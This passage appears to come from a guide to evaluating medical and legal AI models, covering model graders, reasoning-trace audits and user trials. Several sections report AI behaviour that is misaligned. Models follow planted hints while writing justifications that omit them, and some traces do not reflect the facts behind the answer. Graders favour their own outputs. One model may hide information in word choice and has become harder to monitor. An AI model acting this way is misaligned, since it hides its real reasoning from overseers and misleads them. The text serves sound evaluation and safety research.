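A random sample of 200 of B's answers will contain only about four of its 20 severe errors, too few to show how often the grader misses them. The organisation can create more test cases by planting severe errors in good answers, for example by deleting the sentence that tells the patient with black stools to seek urgent care or the one that gives the company owner's deadline.

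In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested six language models as graders of other models that look up results and place orders in a simulated health record. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory test. The graders marked the originals and the copies separately. The originals were needed to check for false alarms, because a grader that flags everything would catch every planted error.

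When the graders saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. They flagged copies containing an error no more often than the originals if the error left the final answer unchanged. When they also saw the model's actions and what the record had returned, they flagged about 7% of the correct runs, and flagged those same faulty copies 81 percentage points more often than the originals. An evaluator should therefore give the grader the patient's notes or the contract as well as the answer. The medically trained grader, MedGemma, did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only grader to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

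A grader's ability to detect omissions needs to be tested separately. Ghafouri cites a study in which graders of AI-written clinical notes detected added or altered content but were close to chance on omissions. A grader with this weakness could miss most of the severe errors, since most of those in NOHARM were omissions.

A grader that flags too many answers can still be useful for deciding what experts read. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), the main grader flagged 44% of 120 medical answers as unsafe, while a majority of clinicians judged 6.7% unsafe. The grader flagged every answer the clinicians considered unsafe, but only 15% of its flags were right. The 44% is therefore useless as an estimate of how many answers were unsafe, but clinicians who read only the flagged answers would have had less than half as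 many to read.

The researchers also tested the grader on a set with a higher proportion of unsafe answers. They selected the answers based on the question and the instructions, because selecting them by the grader's verdict would have biased the result. The grader flagged all seven unsafe answers, but a grader that flags only two thirds of unsafe answers would still have about a 6% chance of flagging all seven. An organisation that uses a grader as a filter should therefore have experts read some of the unflagged answers too.

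### Graders that favour their own answers

A model often grades its own answers more favourably than other models do. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written each one.

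A model that ranks its own answer first may be correct. Claude Opus 5 put its answer above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, but the eight graders together also ranked Claude's answers first most often. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave the same answer. On average, a grader placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the others did. All eight graders ranked their own answers higher, from 0.32 positions for one of the Qwen models to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

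The obvious remedies hardly helped. Without the scoring criteria, the effect averaged 1.26 positions. Showing the graders who had written each answer reduced it by only 0.09, so hiding the names is sensible but doesn't remove the effect. The graders may be responding to a familiar style or to the kinds of evidence they would use themselves. They also ranked an answer about 1.3 places higher when it was twice as long.

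The physicians' review of these answers is not finished, so some graders may have seen real merits in their own answers that the others missed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided this problem by using tasks that a computer can check. Its results show that a grader can be highly accurate and still strongly biased. In a programming test, GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, but when code had failed a check, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass it by mistake if GPT-5 itself, rather than an unrelated model, had written it.

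On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. They had no physicians' verdicts to compare against, so they used the majority vote of five models. The criteria most susceptible to the bias were those that subtract points for faults and those about communication and emergency referrals. This is a problem for anyone counting severe errors, because the grader has to judge fairly whether a model sends a patient to urgent care.

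An organisation comparing A and B could easily choose B as the grader because it is the newest model. B would then be grading its own answers against A's. A grader from another developer is safer, and a panel of graders from different developers is better still, although Pombal and colleagues found that a panel reduces models' bias towards their own answers without eliminating it.

Shared ignorance is harder to detect than favouritism. Li and colleagues point out that a grader and a model from the same family can have the same gaps in knowledge. If both learned from text written before a court overruled a case, B may cite the case and the grader may accept it. A lawyer who checks the citation would find the mistake, but perfect agreement between two graders would not reveal it.

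### Do model graders agree with experts?

For MedHELM, 20 clinicians rated 56 answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and a panel of three models rated the same answers. The panel's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47 (intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement), slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other, which was 0.43. The MedHELM paper presents this as evidence that the panel can stand in for scarce clinicians.

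This evidence is weaker than it seems. A standard program that only measures how similar an answer's text is to a reference answer also scored higher than the clinicians, at 0.44, yet nobody would let it approve a medical model. When experts agree so little, matching them is a low standard. The 56 answers also came from two of the 37 benchmarks, and the ratings didn't distinguish severe errors from minor ones.

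In law, Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 repeat the lawyers' work on the same tasks, then compared how the lawyers and the model ordered the three quality levels.

| Average rank correlation with the lawyers' order | Scoring with a rubric | Comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.200 | 0.375 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.242 | 0.611 |

The smaller and cheaper model agreed with the lawyers more, so an organisation shouldn't assume that the most capable model is the best grader. The figures for rubrics are low partly because the lawyers' own rubric scores hardly matched the intended order, and no grader can agree closely with scores that are mostly noise.

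GPT-5.4 also had a problem that the lawyers didn't. It gave better work more points for good content but then deducted many of those points through the rubric's penalties. Removing the penalties brought its scores much closer to the intended order.

### Evidence that comparisons track accuracy

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, make the best case for trusting a model grader's preferences. They took five well-known tests of knowledge and reasoning and removed any multiple-choice options. A small OpenAI model then compared pairs of answers without seeing the answer key. On four of the five tests, the resulting ranking of models correlated above 0.9 with their ranking by accuracy, and only 6% to 9% of pairs of models were in the wrong order.

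The method worked to some extent even when the grader knew few of the answers. On SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, the grader could answer only 4.9% correctly. Its comparisons put 20% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 38% when it marked each answer as right or wrong. Correcting for style and self-preference changed the rankings little, although both answers were right or both were wrong in almost 60% of comparisons.

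These results seriously challenge the view that preferences only reward style. But the researchers could verify the answer to every question, and Remeli and Hardt say it remains open whether the finding extends to tasks without a verifiable answer. The result is encouraging for medical and legal questions that have one, such as the maximum dose of a drug or the deadline for answering a complaint. It provides little evidence of how well a grader would compare treatment plans or settlement memos, which have no single right answer.

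The rankings also covered 10 to 27 models of very different ability, and the researchers had removed models whose accuracy was within a percentage point of another's. An organisation, by contrast, is comparing two versions that may be nearly equal. In the invented case, 1% of A's answers and 2% of B's contain a severe error, a gap that would only just have met the researchers' threshold.

### Reading the grader's reasons

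Most graders can explain their verdicts, and reading some of the explanations next to the answers is an easy way to find mistakes that don't show up in the total scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* warns that graders can hallucinate and overrate an answer's reasoning. In the case of the patient with black stools, a grader might award the points for urgent care and explain that "the answer advises immediate medical attention", when the answer only suggested seeing a doctor if the knee didn't improve. Perhaps the grader gave credit for that advice because a good answer would have included it.

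Graders can also make the opposite mistake. NOHARM's grader, for example, overlooked actions that an answer only implied. A grader may also judge the wrong task, such as by failing a draft meant for a nurse because it isn't friendly enough for a patient. If the same misunderstanding keeps appearing, the rubric is probably unclear and needs rewording.

The evaluator can automate part of this check by requiring the grader to quote the sentence that earns each point and using a simple program to confirm that the sentence is in the answer. An expert then only has to decide whether the quoted sentence meets the criterion, which takes seconds. If the grader reports that a critical point, such as a warning, is missing, there is no sentence to quote, so the expert should read the whole answer.

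A sensible explanation from the grader doesn't prove that its verdict is right. If the grader favours its own style, the explanation is unlikely to mention that. After changing the rubric or the grader's instructions, the evaluator has to measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity again, on expert-marked answers that weren't used to make the changes.

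## Inspecting reasoning traces for flawed assessments

A mistake in a model's reasoning doesn't show in the answer if it happened to do no harm in that case, so experts and model graders can both approve the answer. Someone who reads the reasoning trace may find the mistake before it affects another patient or client. But the trace is also text that the model generated, and several tests suggest that answers often don't depend on it.

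### What a trace can reveal

A model can overlook a finding and still name the right disease if the other findings point to it. In *DeepSeek-R1 outperforms Gemini 2.0 Pro, OpenAI o1, and o3-mini*, two ophthalmologists classified the reasoning errors of four models. In every model, the two most common causes of diagnostic errors were ignoring an important part of the patient's history and ignoring an important physical sign.

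*Trustworthy Legal Reasoning in 2026* (2026), a review, warns that a model's plausible legal answer may rely on outdated law or on the law of the wrong jurisdiction. Written reasons help explain such errors, as an experiment with human judges in *Silicon Formalism* (2026) shows. The judges had to choose which state's law applied to a dispute. In the South Dakota version, nine judges wrongly chose Kansas law, and five of them argued that the parties did not share a domicile in Nebraska. In the Wyoming version, two judges wrongly chose Nebraska law, and both invoked a public-policy exception to avoid Kansas's cap on damages. These errors would look alike from the rulings alone, but the opinions show that five judges disputed a fact and two deliberately made an exception, which may have been a principled choice.

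Traces can also contain information that is missing from the final answer. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) gave a model 434 descriptions of illness in mothers and children. In 94 cases the model at first gave no usable answer, usually because it ran out of space, but 75 of those traces already contained a diagnosis. When the researchers had the model finish, it usually repeated that diagnosis. But in one case the diagnosis in the trace was heavy bleeding after childbirth with a clotting disorder, and the final answer left out the clotting disorder.

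### Two invented traces, line by line

Suppose version B answers the 68-year-old on warfarin who has a painful knee and black stools. The trace and the reader's notes are invented.

| Line | Invented medical trace | Reader's note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman of 68 on warfarin, painful knee for a week, black stools since yesterday, wants a painkiller. | Accurate and complete. |
| 2 | Ibuprofen with warfarin can cause bleeding, so rule it out. | Correct. |
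| 3 | Iron tablets turn stools black, so the stools are probably harmless. | She never mentioned iron. The model uses an invented fact to dismiss the most dangerous finding. Severe. |
| 4 | A painful knee on warfarin could mean bleeding into the joint, which needs attention today. | A reasonable possibility. |
| 5 | It would help to know whether she takes iron. | A chance to correct line 3, but the model never returns to the stools. |
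| 6 | Answer: avoid ibuprofen and go to urgent care today, because the knee may be bleeding. | The right action, for an incomplete reason. The doubt in line 5 has disappeared. |

The patient gets the right advice, but the model recommends urgent care because of the painful knee. It might therefore fail to send another patient on warfarin to urgent care if she reports black stools and asks about a cough.

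The second invented trace concerns the company owner with the summons. Suppose the company is in Michigan.

| Line | Invented legal trace | Reader's note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal lawsuit. The company received the papers in Michigan 15 days ago. | Accurate. |
| 2 | Michigan's court rules allow 21 days to respond after service within the state. | True in Michigan's own courts, but federal rules govern a federal case. Wrong jurisdiction. Severe. |
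| 3 | Six days are left, so the deadline comes first. | Correct, because the federal period is also 21 days. |
| 4 | The company may have agreed to waive formal service, which would give it longer. | A sensible doubt. |
| 5 | Answer: respond within six days and call a lawyer now. | Correct. Leaving out the doubt in line 4 is a minor fault, since responding early does no harm. |

Michigan's rules allow 28 days when service takes place outside the state, while the federal period is still 21 days. If the model applies Michigan's rule in a federal case to a company served in Ohio, it will put the deadline a week too late.

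### Running a trace audit

The sample of traces should include both right and wrong answers. Wrong answers are the quickest way to learn what kinds of mistakes a model makes, but right answers are needed to measure how often it answers correctly despite flawed reasoning. Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025), in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, began with 20 questions that their best model had answered wrongly. Two doctors traced the errors to three sources: poor use of the facts in the question, gaps in medical knowledge, and faulty logic. Eleven doctors then checked 75 randomly chosen traces for all three. Gaps in knowledge were a bigger problem than faulty logic. But only one doctor read each trace, so the result depends on individual judgment.

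Readers should score the reasoning before they see the answer key, because they will probably be more forgiving of the steps if they know the answer is right. Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, scored reasoning traces in two stages. A language model first rated qualities such as clinical coherence without the key, then rated factual accuracy with it. Physicians checked the ratings.

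Rieff and colleagues tested whether watermarks harm medical answers. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written, and adding one slightly changes the model's choice of words. In Phi-4-14B, one of the worst-affected models, a watermark reduced accuracy by only 3.2 points, but the rate of right answers with at least one flaw in the reasoning rose from 11.4% to 26.3%. Watermarked models also produced nonsense such as "plutonium channels" for potassium channels. Comparing the two versions by exam scores alone would have missed most of the damage.

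Readers then classify each error by kind and severity. For *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025), evaluators checked about 537 steps in 120 legal reasoning chains and added error categories until no new kinds appeared. The table lists categories that would suit the invented case.

| Kind of error | Medical example | Legal example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored fact | Overlooks an allergy in the notes | Overlooks a clause limiting liability |
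| Invented fact | Assumes the patient takes iron | Assumes both parties signed |
| Wrong knowledge or rule | Uses an adult dose for a child | Uses state rules in a federal case |
| Omitted alternative | Never considers pregnancy | Never considers that the claim is too late |
| Early conclusion never revisited | Keeps a diagnosis that a new test contradicts | Keeps a reading of a contract that an amendment changes |
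| Doubt lost from the answer | Presents a possible fracture as certain | Omits that the outcome depends on a missing document |

One mistake can cause several others, so readers need a rule for counting them. *MedEvo* (2026) records the earliest consequential error as primary and later failures as secondary. In the medical trace, the primary error would be the assumption about iron. Readers also have to decide when a model has corrected itself. In *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), an error counts as corrected only if a later action or an explicit retraction resolves that particular defect, and eventual success isn't enough. By this rule, line 5 doesn't correct line 3.

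*LexReward* (2026), which includes a checklist for legal reasoning, allows reviewers to report only defects they can clearly locate. This helps prevent vague complaints that the reasoning "feels weak". Since a missing step has no location of its own, a reader can mark the conclusion that needed it.

Readers should judge an error's severity by the harm it could cause in a similar case. If they considered only the case at hand, every error in a trace that reached the right answer would look harmless.

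As in an expert review, two readers should first work independently. Close agreement is possible: the two ophthalmologists had a kappa of 0.885.

The audit of legal traces in *JPO* (2026) is a good example of how to compare versions of a model. Three legal experts read traces from three versions of a small model on the same 800 criminal cases. The traces were in random order, and the experts didn't know which version had written each one. They marked each trace pass or fail separately on the facts, the article of law, the charge and the sentence. The original version passed on the facts in 62% of traces and on the sentence in 28%. The most heavily trained version passed in 88% and 70%, respectively. Separate marks show which steps have improved, which a single score for the whole trace would not.

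In the invented case, the organisation could read every trace behind a severe error, plus 200 traces per version from the remaining answers. It should report the two groups separately, because combining them would overrepresent severe errors. Suppose readers find a consequential error in 12 of A's 200 traces (6%) and 28 of B's (14%). The eight-point gap has a margin of error of about six points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 traces per version, the margin would be about eight points and the same gap would be inconclusive.

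### Errors in 89 of 1,008 clinical evaluations

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (July 2026), Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from the first visit to planning long-term treatment. In each round, the models had to request information one item at a time before giving a diagnosis and recommending treatment. Seventeen models supplied full reasoning traces. The researchers left the GPT-5 and Gemini models out of the trace audit because those models showed only summaries.

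The audit found errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations (8.8%). The most common were search satisficing (ending the search once a plausible explanation turns up), premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early) and anchoring (holding on to a first impression). Of the 93 errors, 27 were of low severity, 56 medium and 10 high. None was critical, the rating for errors that could directly harm a patient. A language model classified the errors, and the researchers checked its accuracy against one haematologist.

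Error rates ranged from 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM 5 to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. Each model had about 60 evaluations, so the lowest rate is one evaluation with an error and the highest is 16. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. But a model with one error in 60 could have a true rate of almost 9%, so the audit is too small to rank the best models.

The overall rate of 8.8% is not very reassuring, because across all 32 models only 48.7% of diagnoses were fully correct in the first round and 41.6% in the last. Yet 91.1% of the audited evaluations reached the threshold for high-quality reasoning on a scale adapted from one for clinicians, probably because a model can reason sensibly from too few facts. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds. In the last round they obtained only 26%, and often did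 not look at the genetic results needed to choose a treatment. To notice such gaps, a reader needs a list of the information the model could have requested.

Anchoring was also much easier to see in the diagnoses than in the traces. The first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete in 323 model-case pairings, and the last was still wrong or incomplete in 212 of them (65.6%). This is partly because later rounds required more precise diagnoses. A hospital can compare first and last diagnoses even if it can't see the model's reasoning.

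Across the study's 17 models, those with higher reasoning scores tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.56), although the abstract describes the scores as "decorrelated" from accuracy. There were exceptions such as GPT-OSS 120B, which had a high reasoning score but below-median accuracy.

### What lawyers find in legal traces

In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) used Korean court judgments as answer keys for reasoning. They broke each judgment into a tree of issues, with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each. Two independent groups of licensed lawyers then read traces for 44 cases and marked, for each issue, whether the trace raised it and whether the trace reached the court's conclusion. The two groups' scores agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement).

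In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sued for payment after a death. The insurer had to pay only if the death resulted from a sudden, unforeseen and external accident. OpenAI's o3 raised the right issues but was misled by a paramedic's report and wrongly concluded that the person had choked, which Lee and colleagues call a deduction error. EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model, made what they call a decomposition error, because it never broke coverage down into those conditions. A careful lawyer could find the deduction error by checking the trace against the evidence. To find a decomposition error, the lawyer would need to know which issues the trace should have raised, and the issue tree lists them.

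Model graders marked the same traces more leniently than the lawyers did. They tended to accept a wrong legal concept if it resembled the right one, which is a serious weakness when the task is to spot a rule from the wrong jurisdiction.

Models may not often reach the right legal decision through flawed reasoning. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German law, the correctness of the outcome closely tracked how well a model applied the law to the facts, with rare exceptions. Some models, mostly open-weight ones, wrote well-organised solutions that relied on the wrong legal norms. Reviewers who reward good structure could easily overrate these solutions.

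Reviewers must also decide which text to judge. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human-rights cases, evaluates only the reasoning in a model's final output. It treats the hidden thinking as a scratchpad, like a student's notes or a court's private deliberations. This avoids marking a model down for bad ideas that it considers and then drops. But if the final output in the summons case gave only the 21 days, a reviewer using this approach would not learn that the number came from Michigan's rules.

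### Testing whether the answer depended on the trace

To find out whether a step in the trace influenced the answer, evaluators have to change something and run the model again, because they can't establish this by reading alone.

Evaluators can delete a step from the reasoning trace, or the information that step relies on, and check whether the answer changes. They can alter a fact in the question and check whether the trace and the answer change in response. They can also plant a hint, such as a note that option B is correct, and check whether the model follows it and whether the trace mentions it.

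Davies and Bearman (2026) explain in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* why one test of a reasoning trace isn't enough. A model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification, which evaluators can expose by planting hints. It may need to write the trace to compute the answer, even though the words don't describe that computation. Evaluators can test for this by deleting or changing steps. The model may also hide information in its exact choice of words, which evaluators can look for by paraphrasing the trace and checking whether performance drops.

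In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (March 2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues used deletion and hints to test three closed models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models 100 medical exam questions and asked for step-by-step explanations. They then took one reasoning step at a time and blacked out its content in the question. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

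That figure is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a doctor who lost one of them would usually give the same answer. The researchers also found that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, but the correction rate is based on only the eight questions ChatGPT had answered wrongly.

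The results with hints are harder to dismiss. When the researchers added a line stating that a wrong option was correct, ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these tests, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. Real questions often contain such hints. A referral letter may suggest the wrong diagnosis, or the company owner may write that a friend said the deadline was 60 days. If the model adopts the suggestion but justifies the answer as if it had reached it independently, a reader of the trace will look for the cause of the error in the wrong place.

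The models wrote these explanations on request, and the researchers limited Claude's output to 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words. Longer private traces might have mentioned the hints more often.

### When the facts change and the reasoning doesn't

In a larger audit, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (August 2026), Xu, Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on medical exam questions they had altered by, for example, reversing the severity of a condition, negating a finding or changing the patient's age. On average, the models kept the same answer and did not mention the change in their reasoning for 72.9% of these edits to clinical details.

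When asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question. The model's new reasoning still discussed the acute illness, and the model chose the same drug.

Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and considered the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping the answer was usually reasonable and the 72.9% isn't an error rate. The flaw in the traces is that they didn't reflect the edit. The researchers checked this by looking for the new word in the reasoning, which could miss a trace that described the change in other words. But a language model that judged by meaning produced almost the same figure, 74.3%.

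Xu and colleagues also corrupted parts of the reasoning and had the models continue from there, and accuracy barely changed. The models were also no less accurate when they answered without reasoning. This suggests that they could answer many of the questions without the steps they wrote down. However, the researchers could read the reasoning of only 11 models, all small and open. Current models working on difficult cases may depend more on their traces. The rate also ranged from 26% to 96%, and a low rate isn't necessarily good. Meditron-7B had the lowest, but it answered only 24% of the questions correctly and often changed its answers.

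In law, the equivalent test changes the rule and keeps the facts. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested seven open models with 30 cases per test. In one test, a model had to decide whether the facts of a case violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether the same facts violated Article 3, which prohibits torture. Across all the tests, the models named the right authority in at least two thirds of their answers and often in every one. In the tests on human-rights and US Supreme Court cases, however, changing the legal question changed the verdict only 30.0% to 76.7% of the time.

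Two articles can lead to the same verdict, so some of the unchanged verdicts were correct. The researchers also looked at 12 contract cases in which the right answer did change. The models changed their verdicts in six to eight of them (50.0% to 66.7%). Twelve cases are too few for a precise rate, but they show that a correct citation doesn't guarantee that the verdict depends on the cited rule.

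Different tests of faithfulness can produce different results for the same model. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research in which several measures of faithfulness gave conflicting results on the same data, and it distinguishes tests with planted hints from faithfulness in ordinary use. Definitions also differ. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to be sound, meaning that it follows correct standards of reasoning. By that definition, a trace that accurately recorded a model's mistake would not be faithful. That is too strict for an audit, where the reader hopes to find accurate records of mistakes.

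### Newer models and hidden traces

Trace audits may become harder as models improve. Davies and Bearman reviewed what the three leading developers had disclosed by mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, or how well an observer can detect misbehaviour by reading the trace. The model can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and it has more control over what its traces contain. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its traces remained legible and informative. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less in its more powerful models. None of the three publishes a full set of faithfulness tests.

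If version B solves more of a case without writing its reasoning down, its traces will contain fewer errors even if its assessments are no better than version A's. The organisation should therefore count errors and also compare how much each version writes and how often its traces mention the facts that matter.

Many customers never see the full trace because developers withhold it. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman recommend giving raw traces to qualified outsiders such as accredited researchers, and developers have already shared some with METR, a non-profit evaluator. A hospital or law firm will usually have to work with a summary. A summary of the invented medical trace might read "considered bleeding risk and recommended urgent care", which is accurate but omits the mistake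 about iron.

Asking the model to explain its reasoning in the answer doesn't fully solve this, because the request can change the answer. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, compared direct answers with step-by-step answers on 87 tasks using real clinical text. Asking for steps lowered the overall scores of 82 of the 95 models. The drops were small for the best models tested, which were less capable than today's. Still, if staff will use B without asking for an explanation, auditors who ask for one are testing B under different conditions.

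Ferrazzi and colleagues warn that reasoning traces can give readers a false sense of reliability or transparency. Length is a poor guide to quality, though a long, orderly trace may look like careful work. In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, DeepSeek R1 wrote longer reasoning chains than Gemini 3 Pro but answered fewer open-ended questions correctly (80.9% versus 88.9%).

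### What an error in a trace is worth

Errors in traces can provide useful information even if traces are often poor records of what produced the answers. Suppose that 10% of version B's right answers rest on a flawed assessment, meaning one that would produce a wrong answer in a similar case. Suppose also that 5% of traces contain a consequential error even though the assessment was sound. The table shows how much a reader learns from the traces if flawed assessments leave an error in them often, sometimes or no more often than sound ones do.

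| Flawed assessments with an error in the trace | Chance of a flaw if the trace contains an error | Chance of a flaw if the trace is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 4% |
| 20% | 31% | 9% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, four out of five flawed assessments have traces with no errors. Finding an error raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 31%, while a clean trace lowers it only to 9%. Errors can therefore be worth investigating even in a model whose clean traces are very weak evidence that its assessments are sound. In the last row, errors are equally common in the traces of flawed and sound assessments, so neither an error nor a clean trace changes the chance of a flaw.

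Real models are probably not in the last row. In the blood-cancer study, models with better traces tended to be more accurate, and in *BenGER* sound reasoning and correct outcomes usually went together. Neither result shows that the trace produced the answer, but an error in the trace can be a warning sign even if it didn't cause the answer.

Some errors in a trace matter whether or not the trace is faithful. A false statement can mislead a doctor or client who reads the trace. The model could also repeat a false statement about medicine or law in an answer. If B writes that Michigan's rules govern a federal case, the organisation has reason to check what B tells other companies, even if B found this particular deadline in some other way.

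An error in a reasoning trace is much weaker evidence of a flawed assessment if the model explicitly retracts it, or if it was only a possibility the model considered and rejected. Finding an error also doesn't explain why the model gave its answer unless a further test confirms the connection. If one version of a model records much less of its reasoning than another, a difference in their error counts is weak evidence about the quality of their assessments.

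The best use of a serious error is to build a new test from it. *Position* (2026) describes changing the facts that a trace identified as decisive and checking whether the model behaves as the trace implies. For the medical trace, the organisation could keep the warfarin and the black stools but replace the painful knee with a cough. If B no longer recommends urgent care, the organisation has found a dangerous error in an answer, whether or not the trace was faithful. If B still recommends urgent care because of the stools, the remark about iron probably had little influence. The organisation can also test the altered case on version A and on models that show only a summary or no trace.

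## Testing people who use the model on realistic tasks

Version B could pass every altered case and still fail to help patients. The patient on warfarin has to mention her black stools, understand the warning in the answer, believe it, and go to urgent care. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, only about 66% of such patients reach urgent care (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), even if the model's answer is always right.

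Professional users can also correct the model. When a clinic's nurses use a model to draft replies, a severe error reaches a patient only if a nurse misses it. Suppose A and B make severe errors in their drafts at the same rates as in the invented case.

| | Severe errors in 1,000 drafts | Share the nurses catch | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 10 | 70% | 3 |
| Version B, if its errors are as easy to spot as A's | 20 | 70% | 6 |
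| Version B, if its errors are more convincing | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| Version B, if it clearly marks doubtful points | 20 | 90% | 2 |

B could therefore be four times as dangerous as A or slightly safer, depending on how nurses respond to its drafts. The organisation can't work out the catch rates from the drafts alone, so it has to test nurses as they use the drafts.

### Designing a controlled test

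The test needs realistic cases, and experts should agree on the right outcome for each before anyone takes part. For the patient with black stools, the right outcome is seeking urgent care the same day. For the company owner with a summons, it is contacting a lawyer in time to respond within the remaining six days. The participants should be the kinds of people named in the written claim, such as nurses for the clinic and junior lawyers for the New York firm.

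The evaluator then randomly assigns participants to work with A, B or their usual resources, such as a search engine and reference books. Without random assignment, the most enthusiastic AI users might choose B and make it look better than it is. The evaluator needs the group with usual resources because B could beat A even if both leave people worse off than a search engine would.

In a crossover design, each participant works under all three conditions, on different cases, so differences in skill between participants don't distort the comparison. But a nurse who learns from B to ask about blood thinners will probably also ask in the next case, when B isn't available. Varying the order of the conditions spreads this effect evenly across them. Using a separate group for each condition avoids the effect but requires more participants.

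Graders should score the finished work, such as the reply a nurse would send, without knowing which condition produced it. They should count the remaining severe errors, and the evaluator should record the time taken. The main comparison should keep everyone in their assigned group, even those who ignored the model, because some staff will ignore it in practice too.

Such a test needs many drafts when severe errors are rare. If 1% of A's drafts and 2% of B's contain a severe error and the nurses correct none of them, the evaluator needs about 2,300 drafts per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using only hazardous cases, where the rates are 6% and 15%, reduces this to about 180 drafts per version. If the nurses catch half of each version's errors in those cases, the number rises to about 380.

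### The Oxford study of 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a test of this kind at the University of Oxford (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

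The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants handled up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

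The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants with a model, so its success rate was at most about 48%. It was also more likely to name the serious "red flag" conditions. The control group and the model users did about equally well at choosing what to do. Across all the groups, only 43% of these choices were right, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

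Choosing the right course of action matters more to patients than naming the disease, because they can get the right care without knowing its name. The models had no clear effect, good or bad, on that choice. Their own advice was also far from perfect, so the wrong choices weren't entirely the users' fault.

### Where the information got lost

The transcripts show two places where information got lost.

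| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The first loss came from what people told the models and how the models interpreted it. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Sometimes the model misread the message, and in two conversations it focused on a detail that was not central to the scenario, such as the words "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

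The second loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models did so in roughly two thirds of conversations, but only about a third of participants' final answers contained one. Participants chose conditions only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, while 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers were correct.

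Small differences in participants' wording could also change the model's advice. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

These failures call for different remedies. A model could reduce the first loss by asking about missing symptoms, and the second by putting the most urgent possibility first and saying what to do about it. An evaluator who keeps the transcripts can learn why B did badly.

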